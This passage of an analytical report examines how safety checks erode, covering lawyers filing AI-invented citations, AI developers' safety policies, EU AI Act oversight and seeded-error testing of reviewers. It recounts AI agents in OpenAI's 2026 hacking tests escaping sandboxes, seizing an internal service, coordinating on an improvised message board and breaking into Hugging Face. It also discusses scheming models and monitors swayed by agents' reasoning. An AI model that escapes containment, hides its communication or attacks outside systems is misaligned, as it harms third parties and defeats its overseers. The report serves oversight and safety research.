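Skipping the citation check would still usually go unpunished. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and checked the citations they produced. A GPT-4o model from 2024 invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, and the later GPT-5.1 did so for 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain none of these errors 88% of the time with the GPT-4o model and 51% with GPT-5.1. A lawyer who skipped the check with the GPT-4o model would therefore usually file a brief free of these errors, and would learn to trust the tool.

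Lawyers also trust products made for their profession. In United States v. Farris, counsel used CoCounsel, a tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and the brief contained false quotations. Vaquill quotes the appeal court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up sources before answering.

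Production pressure also contributes. Liu and colleagues list several cases in which lawyers said they did not have time to check AI-generated citations carefully. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers on the brief had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

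### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

The penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, although some of these amounts are the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction. Some courts have gone much further than fines. In Farris, the court disqualified the lawyer without pay and referred the matter to the bar. In June 2026, another appeal court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

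A typical fine is probably too small to make a busy lawyer check. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 12% chance of containing an invented case, as with the better model above, and courts notice half of these and fine the lawyer $3,000 each time. The expected fine is $180 per brief, which may be less than the value of the time saved. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or career could be far worse than a fine, so fear of a public scandal may be a stronger deterrent. That fear was evidently not enough at Sullivan & Cromwell, despite the firm's enormous reputation.

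Courts also base the penalty partly on how lawyers respond after someone finds the error. In 2026, one federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened, and another wrote that it might have been. This gives a lawyer who is caught a strong reason to confess quickly, as Dietderich did, but much less reason to check the next brief before signing it.

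Judges have doubted that mild penalties work. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 ruling that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and they found that filings with invented citations kept increasing despite the sanctions. The quarterly fall in 2026 is more encouraging, but Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues did find a higher error rate for GPT-5.1, but they tested only the default models of free ChatGPT up to late 2025, and lawyers may now use newer or better ones.

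If sanctions were the main cause, entries involving lawyers should have fallen more than entries involving people without lawyers, whom judges seldom fine. Lawyers were responsible for just over half of the 99 cases in the database in May 2025, compared with 39% of US entries by October 2026. This is consistent with some deterrence, but the two figures cover different countries, and more people without lawyers may have started using AI. Courts could get better evidence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. This would measure how many false citations reach the court, including those nobody has noticed, but it would miss filings that were submitted unchecked and happened to be correct.

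Some courts have asked for a more specific promise. UNC Law Library says a new state court rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. A specific rule at least sets out what the signer must check, while Rule 11 requires a "reasonable inquiry" without specifying the checks. It may make little difference to lawyers who already knew they had to check, and Sullivan & Cromwell's own policy was just as clear. Courts also normally leave the other side to look for mistakes in a signed brief, whereas a regulator audits the safety cases of the named duty holders in British military aviation.

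## Safety procedures inside AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly write their own safety rules, judge for themselves whether they have followed them, and can change them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards a disaster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later published what its staff had noticed beforehand, which provides some evidence to compare with the paper's argument.

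### Four mechanisms from older accidents

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind the loss of Challenger, the accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They argue that AI companies show all four at once.

Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to overcome those who want speed, as Thiokol's engineers had to. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Three of the four works they cite for it were published between 2014 and 2018, years before the release of ChatGPT, so those three could at most have predicted a reversal at today's companies.

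Past success creates false assurance at AI developers much as it did at NASA. A company tests a model, releases it, sees no disaster, and takes this as evidence that the model is safe and the tests are adequate. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. A good record with one AI model is even weaker evidence about a more capable successor than NASA's safe flights were about the next launch, because those flights used similar hardware.

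Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. Testers may record a worrying result but lack the authority to change a decision. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. People who leave in protest may not be typical of staff, but they provide some of the few first-hand accounts.

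The last mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies likewise define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism may be the most advanced of the four, but they also describe AI governance as "embryonic". If oversight barely exists, it has not weakened, and as with Rehberger's essay, it is hard to identify an earlier standard that companies have moved away from. A company that started with a low standard may be just as dangerous as one that lowered its standard over time, but its records would show no drift.

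Barkett and colleagues support the general theory with a review of 33 studies, which found these mechanisms in every industry it covered. That result is unsurprising, because the review was about how researchers had applied Vaughan's concept. Barkett and colleagues chose their own three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases establish how the mechanisms operate, but not how often they lead to failure.

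Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies fit normalization of deviance, but they also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues add that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They doubt that awareness is enough, but concede that this is hard to verify.

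### A pledge to pause

AI companies publish policies on the safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and revise these policies from time to time. One proposed test uses the revisions to distinguish drift from learning. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and should qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and allowances for competitors' actions should become entrenched.

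Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The content of the revision looks more like normalization of deviance than learning, because it is more permissive and refers directly to competition.

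The argument for such a change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If its competitors carry on, they will build the most capable systems, and the company that paused may lose influence over them. The argument against it is that a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors. A pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead may seldom apply. Barkett and colleagues object more generally that, under policies of this kind, the company setting the standard has a stake in what the standard requires.

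The timing of the revision would be weak evidence of whether competition or new safety findings prompted it. Suppose competitors release an important model every two weeks on average, at random times. About 88% of policy revisions would then come within 30 days after such a release, even if competition had no influence on them. New safety findings are also frequent, so many revisions would come soon after both. The direction of many revisions at several companies, toward looser or stricter rules, would be more informative than the date of one.

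Anthropic announced the change, so it is not practical drift, and it is not a clear case of normalization of deviance either. NASA's reviewers accepted more seal damage because they had come to believe it was safe, whereas a company can make its pause depend on a competitor's position without believing that the danger has shrunk. That is a deliberate trade-off, closer to the conscious calculation that Vaughan did not find at NASA. The change still moved a threshold, and the next revision will start from the new one. But anyone can compare the published versions, so the movement is much easier to detect than it was at NASA.

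### What OpenAI's staff noticed before July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe what people at the company knew and did:

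| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline |
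| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks from the first sighting to realize what its agents were doing outside the company. On 17 July, still unaware of the connection, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It informed Hugging Face the day it made the connection and the public the next day.

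The responders on 27 June had linked the activity to the message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. This is close to structural secrecy, since the information was inside the company and nobody is known to have hidden it. The leaders dealt with the security breach they knew about, and the evaluations restarted.

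The advice on 27 June resembles one round of the cycle that Vaughan described at NASA. It may have seemed reasonable, because an agent in a hacking test is expected to behave like a hacker. That expectation makes a dangerous departure hard to distinguish from normal test behavior, much as NASA's "in-family" label made foam strikes look familiar.

OpenAI staff may also have become used to models escaping their sandboxes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models "have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If each escape led to a repair but no wider review, this would be the best evidence of normalization. But these are second-hand accounts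 from unnamed people, and they don't show whether OpenAI used to respond more strictly.

Other companies had warnings too. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the risks of agents that AI companies use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed models and information.

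Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so at least one breach or faulty test had gone undisclosed for about three months. If nobody noticed the setup error, a check was missing. It would be normalization of deviance only if staff saw signs of the error and came to accept them.

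OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does not stop an evaluation by itself. Staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

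OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. These pauses are evidence that companies do not always put production first. But they came after an incident, as NASA's suspension of shuttle flights did after Challenger, so they do not show that OpenAI would have paused in response to the earlier warnings.

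Outside investigators examined the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's decisions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at behavior between 7 and 13 July. METR said in a statement, reprinted in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, that the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR took no payment, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms.

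The account of the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, the company that missed them. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated them and says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's report had little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by contrast, examined years of NASA's decisions, budgets and waivers.

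### Missing precautions or drift?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology, explain the incident without appealing to drift. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree with security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately against its own agents. They think known methods would have prevented the attack but that AI companies have put too little emphasis on using them. They want better research and tools, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves so that staff adopt the tools. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

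OpenAI emphasizes that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Both accounts can be right, because a company can monitor its agents even when it can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

The lack of monitoring looks more like a precaution OpenAI never adopted than like drift. The company says its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research, so it had apparently never covered these evaluations. Drift would mean that OpenAI had once monitored them and gradually stopped. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so the on-call staff may have had no clear standard to depart from on 27 June.

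Drift could still have contributed to the technical weaknesses. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, much like the separate decisions behind the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. But it presents this as a general lesson, not a finding about what happened in July.

Missing precautions are a weaker explanation for why the warnings people did see had so little effect. Poor communication explains some of this, and a growing tolerance of escapes might explain more. To find out, an investigator would need a list of earlier escapes and a record of who reviewed each one and what they decided. If later escapes got less attention than similar earlier ones, that would be evidence of drift. The cause matters because a company can write a missing rule, but staff who are used to escapes may treat the alerts under it as routine.

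### When staff can no longer check the work

A company can also lose the ability to check its AI systems without relaxing a written rule. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen at Google DeepMind. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case the company had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

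DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. DeepMind set the standard for stealth this high because it assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs. If oversight weakens, a less stealthy model could cause the same harm, so the safety case could become wrong even if the model has not changed.

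The reviewers outline how oversight might weaken. A team starts by using AI for low-risk work such as documentation and testing. The work is good, so the team gives the AI more freedom and checks it less. The AI then takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do, and eventually writes most of the new software or runs much of the research. By then the staff no longer understand the code well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. This could happen even if the AI has no hidden aims.

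This is practical drift, but it is harder to reverse. Staff who no longer understand their own code cannot restore a proper review just by deciding to, whereas the engineer who signs in the morning at the brewery in the earlier example still knows how to inspect a pump and could start again tomorrow.

The reviewers call this pathway "highly plausible" without robust oversight. They based this on brainstorming and analogies with other industries, not on observing teams at Google, so it is a hypothesis about DeepMind. The studies of code review and of learning with AI provide some support, but none followed experienced staff long enough to see whether they lost the ability to check.

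Using AI to do the checking may not solve the problem. METR used AI models to help analyse the OpenAI agents' behaviour, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told a reporter that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". People would still need to understand enough to notice such errors.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also question whether severe harm requires stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion.

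Some of the reviewers' other criticisms recall the Nimrod safety case. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", describe the oversight it was relying on, or specify whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google. The reviewers warn that a safety case promotes understanding only if people do not treat it as a compliance document. But they judged DeepMind's document by the standard for deciding to deploy a model, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or meant it as research. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the document and for being unusually open about its argument. Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, they studied the argument step by step, though they had little access to the company.

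DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers object that developers spend such a period adding abilities that could undermine the conclusion, such as planning and awareness of context, because these also make a product more useful. They want the safety case to specify what would invalidate it, including changes in how the company uses the model. New tests could detect growth in a model's abilities, but not a decline in how much of its work its overseers understand.

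## Proposals for keeping human sign-off on AI effective

Most proposals for keeping human approval of AI effective specify what reviewers need, such as training, time and the power to refuse. The Bedford pilots had all of these and still skipped their check. Fewer proposals would measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is more likely to reveal when sign-off has become a formality.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

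The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The article probably does not cover most reviews of pull requests at software companies.

*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's website, requires companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26*, also on the Commission's website, separately requires organizations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

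Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The US Army added the 2003 shootdowns to its Patriot training, but similar mistakes still occurred in later tests. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for the bias. The law requires the developer to enable awareness, but the developer does not set users' workloads and targets.

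For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" rules out the nurses' primed check, but the two signatures would look the same whether or not the checks were separate. The rule can be waived for police, migration, border and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

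None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

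Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, so whether this is measured depends largely on how auditors test compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two methods. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has heard about overtrust and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and record how many bad outputs they catch. The second method is expensive, needs people trained in psychology or a related field, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change.

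They suggest combining the two, for instance by running the expensive test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But an empty sign-off can clearly pass a checklist. The English children's wards, for example, had a policy and two names on the record. Auditors would therefore also need to test some organizations that had passed, preferably chosen at random.

Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organizational chart is enough to document human oversight.

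### A dozen mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a dozen common assumptions about oversight and explains why each can be wrong.

One assumption is that overseers have the authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Another assumption is that overseers share the goal of the oversight. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

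Explanations can also make oversight worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations harmed their choices more when they came with easily understood explanations. This result partly supports the worry that a coding agent's explanation can mislead a careful reviewer.

The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, this could reflect a good tool or inattentive officers. One remedy is to record the officer's own judgement before showing the system's. Suppose officers agree with the system 80% of the time at first and 95% of the time after seeing its answer. They have then switched to the system's answer in about three-quarters of their disagreements, and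 someone can examine those cases to see whether their first judgement or the system's was right. This would suit risk assessments better than code, because a programmer can't write their own version of every change before reading the agent's.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published in May 2026, is a self-assessment for EU institutions. Institutions can use it to check whether they track error detection and overrides, limit each operator's workload, test operators without the system's help, and insert simulated anomalies to measure operators' accuracy and speed. These questions go well beyond Article 14. But the EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test, and an institution could truthfully tick the box for measuring error detection even if its operators were very poor at detecting errors.

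In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing whether people can detect an AI's failures after they have used it repeatedly. In his research, people whose AI assistance gave them direct answers came to rely on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A test at the end of training would miss this decline, and an announced test might miss it too, as the Bedford pilots' simulator course did.

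### Indicators from ordinary work

Carlucci and colleagues propose that AI developers regularly report figures from their daily operations, which current AI regulation does not generally require. Four of these bear on sign-off:

- The volume of AI-written pull requests compared with reviewers' capacity.
- The quality of a sample of reviews.
- The time from an alert to an intervention.
- The number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules.

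The first would have given a clear warning at the company that doubled its output, but it measures the pressure on reviewers, not how well they cope with it. Counting old exceptions would reveal official permissions that nobody had reconsidered, such as NASA's ten-year-old waivers, but it would not reveal that a reviewer was approving code without reading it.

The time from alert to intervention is hard to define because the first response may not stop the activity. OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 27 June 2026 but let the run continue. A company that timed only its first response would have recorded a success. To measure the time to intervention, it would have to go back to alerts that proved serious and count the days until the activity stopped.

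Sampled review quality is the only one of the four that measures the sign-off itself. An experienced engineer could re-review a random sample of approved changes to see what the first reviewer missed. But serious mistakes are rare. If 1% of approved changes contain one, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If reviewers become careless enough to double that rate, the sample will contain two on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

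Some of these figures would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues want developers to publish only totals or redacted versions. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company, would see the full data in confidence. Nobody yet knows how well the indicators would work.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among the items under review to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Because the company knows how many it planted, it can calculate this rate without waiting for rare real mistakes. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, already does this for some X-ray screeners. The software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. The dangerous commands that most of Claude Code's paid testers approved were also seeded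 errors.

Suppose a company plants 20 errors a month in a reviewer's work, and the reviewer normally catches 80% of them. If each catch is independent, the reviewer will catch 12 or fewer in only about 3% of months. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, that will happen in about 87% of months, so 12 or fewer catches is a useful alarm. The table also gives the results for five planted errors and an alarm at two or fewer catches.

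| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of an alarm with 20 seeds | Chance of an alarm with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 6% |
| 70% | 23% | 16% |
| 60% | 58% | 32% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% |

Twenty seeds a month will quickly reveal a collapse in a reviewer's catch rate, but not a small decline. A reviewer whose rate has fallen to 70% won't trigger the alarm in about three months out of four, although combining several months' results would make the decline easier to detect. Among 30 reviewers who all still catch 80%, about one will trigger the alarm each month by chance. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the reviewer's workload and collect more results before blaming anyone.

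Seeding takes a lot of work. At 14 minutes for each change, as in the earlier example, reviewing 20 seeds would take 4 hours and 40 minutes a month, or nearly all of one day's five hours of review. Somebody must also invent plausible mistakes, record where they are and remove any that the reviewer misses, because a seed left in software is a real flaw. Under the EDPS checklist, planted anomalies are acceptable only where they will not affect individuals or harm operators' performance. That would be hard to guarantee on a children's ward, where testing the second check would mean handing a nurse a wrong dose.

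Planting errors may partly make up for this by making reviewers more alert. In the earlier model of a checker looking for rare faults, adding 20 planted errors to about 440 changes a month would raise the share of faulty items from 1% to about 5%. If the checker adjusted to the new rate, the share of faults missed would fall from 90% to about 67%. The improvement would probably fade if the company stopped planting errors.

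Seeding fails if reviewers learn to recognize the seeds, which they might do if the same colleague writes them all or if they come from an account that submits nothing else. Suppose a reviewer who now catches only 50% of errors recognizes ten of the 20 seeds and catches all of those. They need to catch only three of the other ten to avoid the alarm, which they will do about 95% of the time. The company could then wrongly conclude from its monthly figures that its reviews were working. It could test for this by bringing in seeds from a new author. If reviewers suddenly caught far fewer, they had probably learned to spot the old ones.

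A company that punished low scores for catching planted errors would give its reviewers a strong reason to hunt for those errors instead of reviewing the work. Even with well-designed planted errors and honest reviewers, the score covers only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, and a new AI model may make others.

### Acting on a bad result

Measuring review quality does little good if nobody can stop the work when reviews are poor. Barkett and colleagues propose separating the authority to halt an AI system's release from the authority to ship it, so that managers under pressure to release it cannot overrule those who object. Each stage of a release would go ahead only if there were positive evidence that it was safe, rather than by default unless someone proved it dangerous.

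The public policies of AI developers appear to be weak on this point. Carlucci and colleagues combined several companies' published safety frameworks and related documents into one description of a generic developer. The description named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. It also included a power to pause or restrict a system without naming who held it. Outsiders can't tell whether companies have assigned these powers internally.

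Giving a separate office authority over sign-off would not by itself reveal that sign-off had become a formality, because that office could also approve whatever it received. NASA has separate technical authorities, and they did not prevent the failings over Starliner. An outsider could still ask how often the office had refused or delayed a release. An office that had never done so would deserve a closer look, though the releases might all have been sound.

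Barkett and colleagues also propose that anyone who objects on safety grounds get a written answer, and that the objection go up a reporting chain separate from the managers who want to ship. This would preserve a record of warnings and the reasons for rejecting them. It would do little about reviewers who have stopped reading, because they would have no objections to raise.

No-fault reporting could help there. Barkett and colleagues propose something like American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which uses anonymous reports to find problems in the system rather than people to blame. A programmer who approves 20 changes a day without reading them might admit it anonymously, especially if the workload is the reason. But as Amalberti argued, people often stop seeing a habit as a departure from the rules, and then they don't report it. Reports are therefore better at revealing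 checks that people know have become a formality than checks they still believe work.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Companies have reasons not to look for empty reviews, or not to publish what they find. Barkett and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the companies they assess, and who can publish their own findings. Their model is the NTSB, which investigated the Bedford crash and is independent of both the aviation industry and its regulator.

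The METR and Redwood teams that investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 met these conditions only in part, because they depended on OpenAI for access and did not examine its decisions. They could report honestly on the agents without having any chance to learn whether staff were approving things by habit.

An evaluator embedded in a company for months would see much more of its ordinary work. They could watch reviews, compare practice with the written rules and notice when a check became shorter. But they would depend on the company's goodwill to stay, and might come to share its idea of what is normal. The EDPS discusses Johann Laux's proposal to limit the terms of auditors and other overseers, or to rotate them, for this kind of reason. After a rotation, though, the new evaluator has to learn the systems from scratch and has not seen how carefully people worked a year earlier.

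The auditor that Carlucci and colleagues propose could have a similar problem. If a developer chooses and pays a contracted auditor, the auditor may be independent only in name, as QinetiQ was when it endorsed the Nimrod safety case. A national institute would not need the developer's fees, but it would still need the legal power to demand data.

Independence also matters less if the evaluator sees only what the company has prepared. An outside evaluator who could plant errors without warning the reviewers, and publish the results, would not have to rely on the company's claims about the quality of its reviews. The company would still have to provide access, and a few trusted employees would have to know where the errors were.

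### Dropping a review openly

Some human reviews may not be worth keeping. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that producing another AI output may cost very little, but holding someone meaningfully accountable for it generally requires attention to the particular case. Organizations respond by "preserving the appearance of responsibility", usually through human review. If they can't spare the attention, they could announce that nobody checks certain outputs, so that other people stop relying on the review.

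A review that catches little can do harm if it makes others less careful. Suppose an AI system produces 100 dangerous changes, and testers catch 90% of them when they know nobody has reviewed the code, so ten get through. Now add a human reviewer who catches only ten of the 100. If the testers stay as careful as before, nine get through, so even this poor review helps slightly. But if they relax because a human has approved the code, and miss 20% of the remaining 90, 18 get through. In this invented example, the review does more harm than good once the testers miss more than about 11% of the changes that reach them.

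Dropping some reviews would also free time for the others. The reviewer with 21 changes a day could check the riskiest ones properly and openly leave the rest to automated tests, much as two English hospital trusts allow single checks of some drugs.

The case against dropping a review is that even a weak one can be valuable, for example if it catches half of all serious mistakes. Companies under production pressure will also be tempted to call a review empty because it is slow. Once people stop reviewing a kind of work, they may lose the ability to review it, so the decision may be hard to reverse. Before dropping a review, a company should therefore measure what it catches and check whether the testers have been relying on it.

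Organizations that use high-risk AI in the EU will not have this option once the new rules apply, because they will have to assign someone to oversee the system. If the overseers miss almost all seeded errors, the organization should repair the review or stop using the system. The EDPS is stricter about systems that need frequent human intervention to avoid harm. It says organizations should not put them into production until they have dealt with the risks.

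## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the ten cases. The formal record means the signatures, logs and review documents that an auditor would normally inspect.

| Case | What the rule required | What people did | Pressure | Feedback | Did the formal record look clean? | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | O-rings undamaged by hot gas | Accepted more damage, review by review | Launch schedule, slow redesign | Burned rings on safe flights | Mostly | Fatal accident |
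| Black Hawks | Fighters enter first, radar crews control helicopters | Let helicopters in early, stopped handing them over | Daily convenience | Almost none, apart from some pilots' complaints | Partly, since some habits had official approval | Fatal shootdown |
| Hospital checks | Independent checks, wristband scans, items spoken aloud | Primed checks, scans of copies, ticks for unspoken items | Too few staff, awkward equipment | Little, as the dose was usually right | Mostly | Researchers watched ordinary work |
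| Bedford jet | Full control check before takeoff | Two complete checks in 175 takeoffs | None obvious | None until the crash | Yes | Fatal crash |
| Columbia | No foam strikes on the orbiter | Treated strikes as maintenance | Schedule, shrinking budget | Damaged tiles on safe flights | Mostly | Fatal accident |
| Nimrod | Proper assessment of each hazard | Signed with many hazards open | Cost cuts, two wars | Decades of flying, then a ruptured duct | Signatures yes, reports behind them no | Fatal fire |
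| Patriot | Crew judges whether a track is hostile | Accepted the software's classification | Seconds to decide, training for speed | Errors in tests, which training left out | Yes for the Tornado, disputed for the F/A-18 | Fatal shootdowns |
| AI-written code | A person approves commands and changes | Approved nearly all prompts, reviewed a smaller share of changes | Rising volume | Little, as few changes were reverted | Partly, since the data show unreviewed changes | Planted commands, company data |
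| Court filings | Reasonable inquiry before signing | Signed without checking citations | Deadlines | None unless someone noticed | Yes, until someone looked up the cases | Opponents and judges |
| OpenAI's agent tests | Agents stay in their sandboxes | Continued or resumed tests after warnings | Workload and probably competition | Alerts, and escapes that staff patched | No, since staff had logged alerts | Break-in at another company |

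In seven of the ten cases, people discovered the gap between procedure and practice because it had helped cause serious harm. They found it by studying ordinary work only in the hospital and software cases.

In nearly every case, departing from procedure saved time or trouble immediately but caused harm only when combined with another problem, such as a very cold morning or a forgotten gust lock. The usual evidence of compliance looked much the same whether or not the check had worked.

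Other conditions appear in fewer cases than the theories suggest. The two pilots at Bedford were under no obvious production pressure, and because they sat side by side, no hierarchy kept information from them. Feedback was scarce in most cases, but NASA's engineers examined burned O-rings for years and OpenAI's staff received alerts. More feedback would not have been enough in those two cases, because people explained away what they had.

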